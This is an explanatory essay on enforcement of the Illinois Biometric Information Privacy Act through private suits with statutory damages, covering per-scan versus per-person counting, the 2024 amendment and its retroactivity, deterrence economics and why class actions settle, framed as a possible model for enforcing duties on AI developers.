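# Private lawsuits with statutory damages as a way to enforce AI duties, and what early settlements leave undefined

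## Private lawsuits, fixed damages and the Illinois biometric privacy law

A private right of action lets individuals, not only the government, sue over a breach of a statute. Statutory damages are a sum that the statute fixes for each violation or each person, and a defendant who broke the law owes it even if the person suing cannot show a loss. Several American laws combine the two. The best-known one aimed at a technology is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, which lets people sue private companies that take their fingerprints or scan their faces without written consent. Ferrero reports in *Identifiable to Whom?* (2025) that states considered 22 bills on biometric or facial data in 2023, about half of which closely followed the Illinois text. BIPA also comes up often as a model for laws on artificial intelligence.

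An ordinary negligence suit requires more of the plaintiff (the person suing), who must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed in it, and that the failure caused a loss. The standard of proof is only "more likely than not", according to *Civil Procedures*, a public guide from the U.S. Department of Justice. But privacy plaintiffs tend to have trouble proving the loss and its cause. *BIPA* (2020), an essay on the statute by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, explains that criminals often pool the records stolen in data breaches or sit on them for years, so victims may never learn whose carelessness exposed them. Courts have also long been reluctant to award damages for anxiety or a damaged reputation when nobody lost money or was physically hurt. A fixed sum removes the need to prove either the loss or its cause, so the parties argue instead about whether the defendant did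 what the statute forbids.

The other common way to enforce such a law is to leave it to the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, as Texas (2009) and Washington (2017) did with their own biometric laws. Ferrero argues that attorneys general have small budgets for privacy work and pursue only a few of the worst offenders, while private plaintiffs have reason to pursue minor violations by companies of any size. By 2023 Texas and Washington had brought two cases between them, according to The Record's *Why an Illinois law is at the center of Congress' debate*. Attorneys general can still win large sums from very large companies. In July 2024 Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta over face scans, more than twice the $650 million that Meta, then called Facebook, had paid to settle with its Illinois users. But with so few cases, most employers that use fingerprint scanners are unlikely ever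 to hear from the state.

Business groups object that private lawyers choose their cases for the fees. Tyler Diers of the trade group TechNet told the Associated Press, in Foody's *Unique Illinois privacy law leads to $550M Facebook deal* (2020), that state regulators should handle enforcement and that the existing system serves to "line the pockets of class action attorneys". The objection has some merit, since lawyers typically take 20 to 40 percent of a BIPA settlement, according to figures Ferrero cites.

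### What BIPA requires, and what a breach costs

The Illinois law defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It excludes a much longer list of items, including photographs, signatures, demographic data, descriptions of height or eye colour, and information captured from a patient in a health care setting. "Biometric information" is a wider category that covers anything based on an identifier and used to identify an individual, whatever format a company converts it into. For example, a thumbprint is an identifier, and the file a computer makes from it is biometric information. Courts later heard several disputes about these terms, including whether a face scan made from a photograph counts.

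The law applies to private entities but not to government agencies, contractors working for them, or financial institutions already covered by a federal privacy law.

Section 15 holds the duties:

- A company holding biometric data must publish a written policy with a retention schedule. It must destroy the data once the original purpose is met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company if that comes sooner.
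- Before collecting anything, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and must get a written release. An employer may make the release a condition of the job, and since August 2024 an electronic signature is enough.
- It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data. Consent does not lift this ban.
- It may not disclose the data without consent, except to complete a financial transaction the person asked for, or where a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
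- It must protect the data with "the reasonable standard of care within the private entity's industry", and at least as well as it protects its other confidential records.

The law allows companies to use fingerprint clocks and face recognition if they ask for consent properly. The central duty is easy to check, since the employee either signed a release before the first scan or did not. The last duty, reasonable care, is harder to check because a court has to find out what careful firms in the industry do, and in a young industry they may not have consistent practices yet.

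Section 20 gives "any person aggrieved" by a violation the right to sue. For each violation, a winning plaintiff recovers $1,000 from a company that was negligent, or $5,000 from one that acted intentionally or recklessly (in conscious disregard of the risk). If the actual loss was larger, the plaintiff recovers that instead. The court can also order the company to change its conduct and to pay the plaintiff's legal costs. The costs matter because a single $1,000 claim would not cover a lawyer's fees, though most BIPA suits are class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people with similar claims. The law did not make clear whether "for each violation" gives a worker who scans a finger twice a day one claim or hundreds, and the legislature took up that question only in 2024.

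### A bankruptcy in 2008 and seven quiet years

Illinois passed the law because of one company, Pay By Touch, which ran the largest fingerprint scanning system in the state. Shoppers used it to pay at supermarkets and petrol stations. The company went bankrupt and stopped providing the service in March 2008. According to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008), Representative Kathy Ryg told her colleagues on 30 May that thousands of customers were wondering what would happen to their data, and that a California bankruptcy court had just approved the sale of the database. An early draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* named Pay By Touch in its findings. The findings in the final text give a more general concern, that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint.

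Ryg knew of no opposition, nobody asked a question, and the House passed the bill 113 to 0. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008) gives a Senate vote of 58 to 0 the month before and the governor's signature on 3 October. The only large change it lists is the House's removal of public agencies, which the bill had first covered. With so little debate, judges later had little evidence of what legislators meant by the bill's words. A defence lawyer told Legal Newsline in *Ill. facial recognition law leads to wave of class actions against Facebook* that the findings pointed to payments and security checks, which left the law's application to photo tagging "far less clear".

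At first, the statute led to almost no lawsuits. John Fitzgerald, a lawyer who wrote a book on it, told Foody that he could find no case from before 2015. In December of that year, a federal judge in Illinois was still "unaware of any judicial interpretation of the statute", as Insler notes in *How to Ride the Litigation Rollercoaster* (2019).

Lawyers and a business group have given accounts of why lawsuits under the Illinois law were slow to arrive. Christopher Dore, whose firm Edelson sued Facebook in 2015, told Legal Newsline that the law came before Facebook's photo-tagging tool and that companies operating nationwide had overlooked the law. Defence lawyers at Winston & Strawn wrote in *Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2018) that class-action lawyers had "discovered" a new tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Bad Match* (2021) dates the real increase in lawsuits to 2016, when a court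 approved the first class-wide settlement. These accounts are broadly consistent, though all come from people with a side in the litigation. None suggests that companies were obeying the law in the meantime. A right to sue does little to enforce a law until someone notices a violation and a lawyer thinks the case is worth bringing.

Once lawyers noticed the law, the typical defendant was an employer that used fingerprint time clocks. The clocks had become cheap, at a few hundred dollars each, and they stopped workers from clocking in for absent friends. Insler counted more than 200 companies sued by early 2019, most of them over these clocks.

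### Rosenbach v. Six Flags

Under section 20, only a person "aggrieved" may sue. Defendants argued that someone who had lost nothing was not aggrieved, which could have ended most of these suits. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019).

In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son Alexander a season pass to an amusement park, which he visited on a school trip. He had to scan his thumb to collect the pass. When his mother asked for the paperwork, he told her there was none. According to the complaint, the park gave neither of them written notice, obtained no release, and kept the print although Alexander never went back. Rosenbach sued on behalf of her son and everyone in the same position, but she did not claim that anyone had misused the print.

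A lower appeals court held that a merely "technical" breach was not enough to let someone sue. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling for three reasons. First, when Illinois legislators want plaintiffs to show actual damage, they write that into the statute, as in the state's consumer fraud law, and they had not done so in BIPA. Second, in its ordinary legal meaning, "aggrieved" describes a person whose legal right has been invaded, as Illinois judges had held as early as 1913. Third, BIPA is enforced only through private suits and aims to prevent leaks that nobody can undo, so making people wait for a leak before they could sue would defeat that aim.

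Filings rose sharply in 2019, but counts differ. Ferrero cites a tally of 9 cases in 2018 and 134 in 2019, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites close to 300 for 2019, almost four times the year before. The Chamber's count is more plausible, because 9 cases in 2018 is hard to reconcile with Insler's figure of 200 companies sued within a few years.

Rosenbach settled the matter for Illinois courts, but plaintiffs in federal court must also have standing. Under the US Constitution, this requires a concrete injury, whatever a state law allows. In 2016 a federal judge dismissed a suit by a woman whose fingerprint opened a rented locker, reasoning that she must have known the machine would keep the print until she came back. But in Patel v. Facebook (2019) the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that making a face template (a numerical representation of a face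 that can be compared with others) without consent is itself a concrete injury to privacy. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, reached a similar result in 2020 in a case about a cafeteria vending machine that took fingerprints, and likened the injury to trespass.

### The stages of a lawsuit

Rosenbach won on a question of law at an early point in her case, before anyone had proved anything. A US civil case usually runs in this order:

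1. **Complaint.** The plaintiff files a document setting out the facts and the legal claim, and delivers a copy to the defendant.
2. **Motion to dismiss.** The defendant argues that the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim, or that the plaintiff lacks standing. If the judge refuses, the two sides must hand over evidence to each other, a process called discovery.
3. **Class certification.** The judge decides whether the case may proceed for the whole class. In the Facebook case the class was Illinois users for whom the company had created and stored a face template after 7 June 2011.
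4. **Summary judgment.** If the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts, the judge can decide without a trial. Amazon and Microsoft won this way in 2022, Pandit writes on the labour-law site OnLabor, because their conduct had taken place mainly outside Illinois.
5. **Trial.** A jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides what happened and who wins. Federal civil cases that got this far took a median of 33.7 months from filing in the year to June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government*.
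6. **Appeal.** The loser asks a higher court to correct the result. Sometimes a court allows an interlocutory appeal, on one question while the rest of the case waits. Rosenbach was one of these.

A precedent is a ruling that later courts must or may follow, and only some stages of a lawsuit can produce one. A complaint does not, and neither does a jury's verdict, which decides one dispute without giving reasons. A trial judge's written opinion on a motion to dismiss, class certification or summary judgment may persuade other judges but does not bind them. Binding precedent comes from appeals, which can follow any of those rulings. For instance, the Ninth Circuit's decision on standing in Patel arose from a dispute over class certification.

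Even a ruling on appeal can leave questions open. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), the Seventh Circuit chose between two trial judges' conflicting opinions on when a device maker controls the face data on a customer's phone, and upheld the dismissal of the case. But the appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the face templates were biometric identifiers. It was also predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read an Illinois law, and that court remains free to read it differently.

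The parties can settle at any stage. The defendant pays, usually without admitting fault, and the class members give up their claims in a section of the agreement called the release. Earlier appeals court rulings still stand, so Patel remains in force even though Facebook settled. Questions the judge had not yet decided remain open, and the next company facing them learns only how much the last one paid. Plaintiffs have filed several thousand BIPA suits since 2018. Ferrero found that by April 2025, only nine Illinois Supreme Court cases and 29 federal appeals cases had even mentioned the statute, or roughly one for every hundred suits. Only one case had gone to trial, and the parties settled it before final judgment.

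BIPA plaintiffs have recently begun to shift from suing over time clocks to suing over AI software, according to Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers*. They can still rely on a statute that names voiceprints and face scans and specifies the notice a company must give. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice or a hiring model's score would need a law that defined the harm and the duty as clearly, and a case that went far enough for a court to interpret that law. Can suits of this kind establish what AI developers must do?

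## How the damages are counted and how large they become

The sum at stake in a BIPA case is the product of three numbers:

total = people × violations per person × sum per violation

The statute fixes damages at $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The size of the workforce or customer base limits the number of people, but the number of violations per person can reach the thousands, depending on what counts as a violation. Someone who scans a finger at the start and end of each shift, 250 days a year, makes 500 scans a year. At the lower sum, a company with 100 such workers faces $50 million for one year if every scan counts as a violation, but $100,000 if each worker counts only once.

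Reginald Clay, a commercial truck driver, alleged that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its sites. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the Seventh Circuit put his possible award at $7.5 million (1,500 × $5,000) if the railroad acted intentionally and each scan counts separately. If damages are counted per person, he could recover at most $5,000. Between 2023 and 2026, Illinois law moved in four steps from per-scan towards per-person counting.

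### Five years of claims, and a claim for every scan

BIPA sets no deadline for suing. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers, Inc.*, decided on 2 February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court applied a five-year limit to all claims under the statute. The employer had argued for the one-year limit that Illinois applies to the "publication of matter violating the right of privacy". The worker suing it wanted the five-year limit that covers claims with no deadline of their own. A lower appeals court had applied one year to claims about selling or disclosing data and five years to the rest. Both sides told the Supreme Court that two deadlines for one statute made no sense, and the court agreed.

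That choice raises two of the three numbers. A worker who makes 500 scans a year makes 2,500 in five years. The class also grows, because people leave and others replace them. A warehouse with 100 jobs that replaces 50 workers a year will have scanned about 150 people in one year and 350 in five.

The Illinois Supreme Court decided *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023) fifteen days later. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, which made its employees scan a finger to see their pay stubs and use the computers. She alleged that it did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle argued that a company can collect or disclose a fingerprint only once, so her claim arose with her first scan under the new law in 2008 and she had sued too late. Under that reading, once the deadline had passed, a company could keep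 scanning the same employee without consent and without legal risk.

The court rejected White Castle's reading by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the system must capture the fingerprint again each time to compare it with the stored print. BIPA also requires a company to say how long it will be "collecting" the data, which implies that collection happens more than once. White Castle had relied on the words "unless it first", which come before the duty to get consent. The majority held that these words describe when consent must come and do not limit the duty to the first scan. A separate claim therefore arises with every scan and every transmission to another company.

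White Castle estimated that this reading exposed it to more than $17 billion in damages. Mondaq's *BIPA Litigation Update* says the estimate covered about 9,500 people, which works out to roughly $1.8 million each. The majority acknowledged the concern about excessive awards but held that the legislature should address it, and invited legislators to clarify their intent.

### The amendment of August 2024

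The legislature responded by amending the law within a year and a half. Under the amendment, which took effect on 2 August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits "a single violation", for which that person may have "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosure of the same data to the same recipient.

The table compares the two ways of counting in four cases about repeated scans. The amounts assume the $5,000 sum, except for White Castle's own estimate and the Seventh Circuit's figure in billions for the Willis class. Lewis Brisbois' *A Significant Win For Illinois Businesses* (2026) gives the size of that class.

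| Claim | People | Every scan counts | One recovery each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay v. Union Pacific | 1 | $7.5 million | $5,000 |
| Gregg v. Central Transport (at least 700 violations alleged) | 1 | $3.5 million | $5,000 |
| Willis v. Universal Intermodal | more than 2,800 | billions | about $14 million |
| Cothron v. White Castle | about 9,500 | more than $17 billion | about $47.5 million |

If damages are counted per scan, the total for the Willis class would pass $1 billion once each member had scanned 72 times, which takes about seven weeks of clocking in and out.

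*Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026), written by three defence lawyers, describes gaps in the limit. The limit applies to collection without consent and to disclosure, but does not expressly cover the duties to publish a retention policy, to refrain from profiting from the data and to protect it with reasonable care. A second method of collection or a second recipient may also allow a second recovery. For instance, a worker whose employer took a fingerprint without consent and sent it to two vendors might claim once for the collection and twice for the disclosures, for a total of $15,000 at the higher sum of $5,000 each.

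Now that violations are counted at close to one per person, the total depends mainly on the number of people. *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge let a separate case against the railroad proceed as a class action for what may be more than 22,000 truck drivers. One recovery of $1,000 to $5,000 each would total between $22 million and $110 million. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) describes a far larger class action, over photos on Apple's phones. A total of $32.5 billion equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, with only one scan counted per person.

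### Whether the limit reaches older cases

The legislature did not say whether the amendment covered suits already in court, and judges disagreed. In November 2024 Judge Elaine Bucklo applied the new limit to John Gregg's suit against his employer, the trucking company Central Transport, and dismissed it, according to Miller (2024), in *BIPA reforms surviving court challenges for now*. Federal courts can hear a state-law dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and a single recovery falls well short of that. In March 2025 she withdrew the decision and held that the amendment did not apply to older cases, as Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* recounts. At least two other federal judges and several state courts reached the same conclusion, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan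 Recovery Held Retroactive*.

The Seventh Circuit took up three of the federal cases together: Clay's, Gregg's and a class action brought by Brandon Willis. At the February 2026 hearing, one judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

Under Illinois law, when legislators do not say which cases an amendment covers, a "substantive" change, which alters people's rights and duties, applies only to later conduct. A "procedural" change, which alters how courts enforce those rights, also applies to pending cases, and Illinois courts treat changes to remedies as procedural. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that the amendment changed only the remedy. Legislators had placed it in section 20, which deals with damages, and left the duties in section 15 unchanged. Its main clause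 also concerns what a person may recover and does not change what a company may do.

The plaintiffs argued from the words "a single violation" that if each scan was a violation under Cothron, the amendment turned 1,500 violations into one, a change of substance and not only procedure. A trial judge in an earlier case had found this persuasive, writing that the difference between one injury and more than a thousand "strikes the Court as a matter of substance". The Seventh Circuit answered that in Cothron the Illinois court had decided only when a claim arises for the purpose of the filing deadline. The court had not interpreted section 20, which governs how many awards a plaintiff can collect.

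This is the weakest part of the Seventh Circuit's opinion. The Illinois court had agreed in Cothron that a company violates section 15(b) with every scan, not just the first, and the Seventh Circuit conceded that Cothron sometimes used "violation" and "claim" interchangeably. But the Illinois court had also doubted that the statute required an award for every scan, and had asked legislators to clarify the point. The Seventh Circuit's reading fits that history well.

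As in the Samsung case, the Seventh Circuit was only predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. In Cothron, it had put its question to the state court. Some observers expected it to do so again, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026), but the judges considered Illinois law on the point settled enough to answer for themselves. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but not Illinois state courts. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, written after the ruling, reported that the state's appellate courts had not yet addressed the issue. As of June 2026, Duffy and colleagues still thought the state courts could reach a different conclusion.

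Until they rule, an older claim may be worth far more in state court than in federal court. The Clay ruling may also send some claims to state court by reducing them below the minimum amount for federal court. For most class actions that minimum is $5 million, so a class claiming $5,000 per person would need more than 1,000 people.

### How large a deterrent needs to be

The usual economic argument for a fixed sum well above the victim's loss begins with the violations that nobody pursues. Suppose that each violation does a certain amount of harm, and that only a share *p* of violations ever leads to payment. A company that pays only for the harm in those cases bears a fraction *p* of the damage it causes, so breaking the law may be cheaper than obeying it. To make the expected payment equal the harm, the penalty has to be:

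penalty = harm ÷ *p*

If a company scans 10,000 workers without consent and does $100 of harm to each, the total harm is $1 million. If one worker in ten sues and wins, paying those 1,000 workers $100 each costs the company only $100,000. A penalty of $1,000 per worker ($100 ÷ 0.1) raises the company's payout to $1 million, which equals the total harm.

A class action covers all 10,000 workers in one lawsuit, so *p* for this company is close to 1 and the right penalty falls to about $100. The $1,000 penalty makes up for workers who never sue, but the class action includes those workers. If the law still sets the penalty at $1,000, the company owes $10 million, ten times the harm. If damages are counted per scan, at 500 scans per worker, it owes $5 billion for one year.

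A good reply is that *p* also depends on whether anyone sues the company at all. If lawyers find only one offending company in ten, a penalty of ten times the harm is still right on average, even when the class action against that one company covers every worker. During BIPA's seven quiet years, *p* was close to zero for everyone. The case for reducing the sum is therefore strongest for practices that are easy to see, such as a fingerprint clock at a factory door, and weaker for software that makes face templates from photos without the user noticing.

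The formula also requires an estimate of the harm, and nobody has a reliable one for losing the chance to refuse a scan. The $100 used above is invented. With *p* at 1, a $1,000 penalty is right only if each missing consent form does $1,000 of harm. Some people would accept that figure because a fingerprint can never be replaced, but many employers would not.

In her own case, Cothron justified per-scan counting differently, arguing that it gives a company that failed to ask for consent at the start a reason to correct the mistake. If each person can recover only once, further scans of the same worker add nothing to the damages. The plaintiffs in Clay argued that the amendment had removed the financial incentive to stop. The Seventh Circuit accepted that companies weigh the cost of complying against their possible liability, but replied that every change to a remedy affects behaviour and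 that Illinois law still treats such changes as procedural.

That reply settles the legal label but doesn't answer the economic point. Some incentive to comply remains, because each new employee adds another recovery, a court can order the company to stop, and a company that carries on after a complaint will struggle to call its later violations merely negligent. Cothron's rule on timing also still applies, so each scan gives the worker a new five-year period to sue, though not for more money.

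### Awards below the maximum

Under section 20, a winning plaintiff "may recover" the fixed sums. In Cothron the Illinois Supreme Court observed that this wording appears to make damages discretionary, so a trial judge in a class action could choose an amount that would deter future violations "without destroying defendant's business". The court made this remark in passing, on a question it did not have to decide, but defence lawyers soon seized on it. *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve For Defendants* (2023) suggested that it might prove the most important part of the decision. The Seventh Circuit has since relied on the remark in Clay, where it also read the words "at most" in the amendment as further evidence that a plaintiff may receive less than the full sum.

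The remark had already undone the first BIPA jury verdict. Richard Rogers, a truck driver, had sued the railway company BNSF over fingerprint scans at its Illinois yards. In October 2022 a federal jury in Chicago found that BNSF had broken the law recklessly or intentionally 45,600 times, which matched the estimated number of drivers in the class. Without having the jury decide the amount per violation, Judge Matthew Kennelly multiplied 45,600 by $5,000 and entered a judgment of $228 million. The award thus counted each driver once, four months before Cothron allowed a claim for every scan.

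After Cothron, that calculation no longer worked. If damages are discretionary, someone has to decide the appropriate amount, and Kennelly concluded in June 2023 that BNSF was entitled to have a jury do it. He kept the finding that BNSF was liable and ordered a new trial on damages alone, as *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2023* (2023) reports. That trial never took place, because BNSF settled in 2024 for $75 million, about a third of the original award, or roughly $1,600 per driver before lawyers' fees.

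A second jury would have had little to guide it, because an award that deters violations without destroying the business could be almost any amount for a company as large as BNSF. The three dissenting judges in Cothron complained in July 2023 that the majority had given trial courts no guidance on setting discretionary damages. Once a jury can choose the amount, the parties also have reason to argue about how badly the company behaved and whether anyone suffered, which are disputes a fixed sum is supposed to avoid.

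The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits statutory damages by forbidding penalties wholly out of proportion to the offence. The US Supreme Court applied this test in St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams (1919), a case about an Arkansas law that let passengers collect between $50 and $300 from a railway that overcharged them. The court upheld a $75 penalty for an overcharge of 66 cents, more than 100 times the loss. It reasoned that the state could consider the public's interest in making railways keep to the set fares, not only the passenger's loss. By that standard, $1,000 for one person's fingerprint appears constitutional.

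The harder problem is the total when damages for many violations are added together. In Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered a $925 million award under a federal telemarketing law, for about 1.85 million calls at a fixed $500 each. It held that such a total can be unconstitutional even if $500 for one call is not, and told the trial judge to reconsider the award. The argument against limiting the total is that the award is large only because the company broke the law so many times, and a limit would reduce damages most for the worst offenders.

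That argument is more persuasive when damages are multiplied by the number of people than by the number of scans, because each additional person without a consent form is another person wronged, whereas a worker's second scan of the day adds little to the wrong done by the first. The 2024 amendment has removed most of the totals that came from repeated scans, so a constitutional challenge to a BIPA award would now probably concern a very large class, such as the one suing Apple.

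## Why and when biometric privacy cases settle

Young reports that by early August 2026 the Seventh Circuit had denied Apple's appeal against class certification. Holland (2026) reports in *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* that by late October the trial judge had also largely rejected the company's attempt to avoid "either a trial or a settlement payout". Unless a later ruling changes this, Apple will have to go to trial or settle. The railway BNSF is the only BIPA defendant known to have taken a case to a jury verdict, and it settled after losing.

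### The bargaining model

Economists usually explain this choice with a model that William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner developed in the early 1970s. Call the award that a winning plaintiff would receive J. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at p₁ and expects to spend c₁ on a trial. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at p₂ and expects to spend c₂. A trial is then worth p₁J − c₁ to the plaintiff, who should accept any offer above that. The defendant expects a trial to cost p₂J + c₂ and should pay anything below it. They can agree if the first figure is lower than the second, which comes to:

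(p₁ − p₂)J < c₁ + c₂

The left side is the gap between the two parties' estimates of what the case is worth, and the right side is what they would save in total by skipping the trial.

Suppose 1,000 workers claim $1,000 each, so J is $1 million, and a trial would cost each side $200,000. The workers' lawyers put the workers' chance of winning at 70 percent, and the employer puts it at 50 percent. The workers should accept anything above $500,000 ($700,000 − $200,000) and the employer should pay anything below $700,000 ($500,000 + $200,000), so both should prefer any settlement between those amounts to a trial.

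Now suppose the workers claim the higher sum of $5,000 each, and nothing else changes. They want at least $3.3 million and the employer will pay at most $2.7 million, so the case goes to trial. With these odds and costs, that happens whenever J is above $2 million. Larger stakes therefore make a trial more likely when the plaintiffs rate their chance of winning higher than the employer does. If each side's costs also rose fivefold, to $1 million, the two sides would settle again. But costs usually grow more slowly than stakes, because the same witnesses can explain a fingerprint clock whether the workers claim $1,000 or $5,000.

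BIPA widens the gap slightly, because a company that loses may also have to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs. That adds c₁ to the amount at stake, so the condition becomes (p₁ − p₂)(J + c₁) < c₁ + c₂.

If the two sides agree about the odds, the left side is zero and they should settle whatever the stakes. Many time-clock cases probably fit this description, because the employer either has signed releases or does not, and since Rosenbach it can no longer defend itself by arguing that nobody was hurt.

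### Why high stakes did not lead to trials

After Cothron allowed a claim for every scan, the parties could disagree about the size of the award (J) as well as its likelihood. White Castle estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion. If the two sides differed by one percentage point on the chance of such an award, their expected awards would differ by about $170 million, far more than any trial would cost. The simple model therefore suggested a trial, but White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker.

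One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a business worth $20 million faces a $50 million judgment, the two sides are bargaining over at most $20 million, and less after bankruptcy costs and lenders who rank ahead of the plaintiffs are paid. The lower figure makes a deal easier. The owners may also pay more than their expected loss to avoid the risk of a judgment. If they have a 30 percent chance of losing the whole business, their expected loss is $6 million, but a family with all its wealth in the company might pay $8 million to settle.

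Class certification can increase that risk without changing the expected award. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of winning $1,000. If they sued separately and their cases depended on different facts, about 1,000 would win and the company could plan on paying $1 million. In a single class trial, the company has a 90 percent chance of paying nothing and a 10 percent chance of paying $10 million. The average payment is the same, but a cautious company would pay more than $1 million to avoid the gamble. Posner, by then a federal appeals judge, used similar reasoning in Rhone-Poulenc Rorer (1995) to undo the certification of a class of haemophilia patients who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 earlier trials.

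This reasoning fits BIPA less well. Claims against one employer usually turn on the same missing form, so the workers would mostly win or lose together even in separate suits. Few people would bring a $1,000 claim alone, so much of the pressure to settle comes from more people having a lawyer. Still, certification removes one of a company's last ways out of the case. ITS Technologies & Logistics contested certification and lost in 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that defends such cases. *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement* (Levine, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had agreed to a settlement worth an estimated $964 to each worker who had used its hand or fingerprint clock.

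Many defendants also have an insurer. In West Bend Mutual v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan (2021), which involved a tanning salon, the Illinois Supreme Court held that an ordinary business liability policy could cover a BIPA claim. An insurer whose policy is capped at $1 million might prefer to risk a trial rather than settle, since the insured company pays anything above the cap. To prevent this, Illinois law can make an insurer pay the whole judgment if it unreasonably refused a settlement offer within the cap. The cap is therefore an obvious amount for plaintiffs to ask for. Insurance can also delay a settlement while the company and its insurer argue about whether the policy applies. At least six of the 182 suits in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Litigation Tracker* were disputes about insurance.

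The lawyers for a class have their own reason to settle, because they pay for the case and collect a share of what the class recovers. Suppose a company offers $3 million and the lawyers' share is a third. The lawyers would get $1 million and the class $2 million. A trial with an even chance of a $10 million award would bring the class $3.3 million on average and the lawyers $1.7 million, but if the trial took another $1 million of the lawyers' work, they would be left with $0.7 million. The lawyers would therefore do better with the settlement, even though the class would do better on average at trial. Few clients will object, since each has at most a few thousand dollars at stake. This conflict of interest is one reason a class settlement needs a judge's approval.

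Plaintiffs' lawyers can also raise the defendant's costs directly. Many consumer contracts rule out class actions and send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that sets no precedent. According to Squire Patton Boggs, some plaintiffs' firms respond by bringing thousands of nearly identical claims at once, and the company may owe millions of dollars in arbitration fees regardless of the claims' merits. This raises c₂ in the model, so the company will pay more to settle even a claim it expects to win.

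### Facebook's $650 million settlement

Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over Tag Suggestions, a feature that compared faces in new photos with stored face templates and proposed names for them. They said the company had never obtained their written consent. The cases moved to a federal court in San Francisco, where Judge James Donato refused to dismiss them in 2016 and certified the class in April 2018. He had scheduled a trial for that July, but the Ninth Circuit paused it to hear Facebook's appeal. Facebook lost that appeal, Patel v. Facebook, in August 2019. On 21 January 2020 the US Supreme Court declined to take the case, and eight days later Facebook announced that it would pay $550 million to settle.

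By then, Facebook had run out of ways to end the case before trial. The class had about 6.9 million members, so damages would have come to $6.9 billion at $1,000 each, or $34.5 billion at $5,000 each. Facebook made a profit of $18.5 billion in 2019 and could have survived the lower figure, so fear of ruin doesn't explain the settlement well. Its final payment of $650 million makes sense if it saw a 9 percent chance of losing $6.9 billion, or a 2 percent chance of losing $34.5 billion. Even a company with a fairly strong defence could have estimated its risk that way.

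The parties added the extra $100 million because Donato refused to give the original deal preliminary approval in June 2020. He objected partly to how steeply it discounted the statutory damages. Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off for class members and delete their templates unless they consented. The judge approved the settlement in February 2021, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it a year later. Donato also held down the lawyers' fees. Bradley's *What to Expect When You’re Expecting a Biometric Class Action* (2022), a law firm's review of 15 settlements, found that lawyers received 15 percent of the fund ($97.5 million) in this case and 33 to 35 percent in all the others.

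That left $552.5 million for the roughly 1.6 million people who filed claims, or about $345 each. The fund came to $94 per class member.

In November 2021 Facebook went further and announced that it would delete more than a billion face templates worldwide. The lawsuit was probably one reason, although the company was also under pressure from regulators and the public. No court ever decided whether Tag Suggestions had broken the law, but the settlement gave later plaintiffs a figure to cite. *Biometric Privacy Trends in the United States*, from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, says the settlement encouraged further class actions, and lists settlements with Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million), McDonald's ($50 million) and Snapchat ($35 million).

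### How many cases settle, and for how much

Nobody has a reliable count of how many BIPA suits plaintiffs have filed or how those suits ended. Several groups have tried, and most have an interest in the answer:

- Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, wrote for the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose corporate partners have included Amazon, Google and Meta. All three have been BIPA defendants.
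- Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, work for Analysis Group, a consultancy that sells economic analysis to parties in lawsuits.
- The law firm Duane Morris, whose figures appear in Legal Newsline (2026), defends companies against class actions.
- The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which publishes the tracker, campaigns against surveillance.

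The table gives the main counts of suits filed, along with a federal figure cited by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

| Who counted | Courts | Period | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | federal | 2015 to 2021 | 370 |
| Harger | state and federal | up to November 2022 | 677 |
| Fensom and colleagues | federal | January 2015 to September 2024 | 909 |
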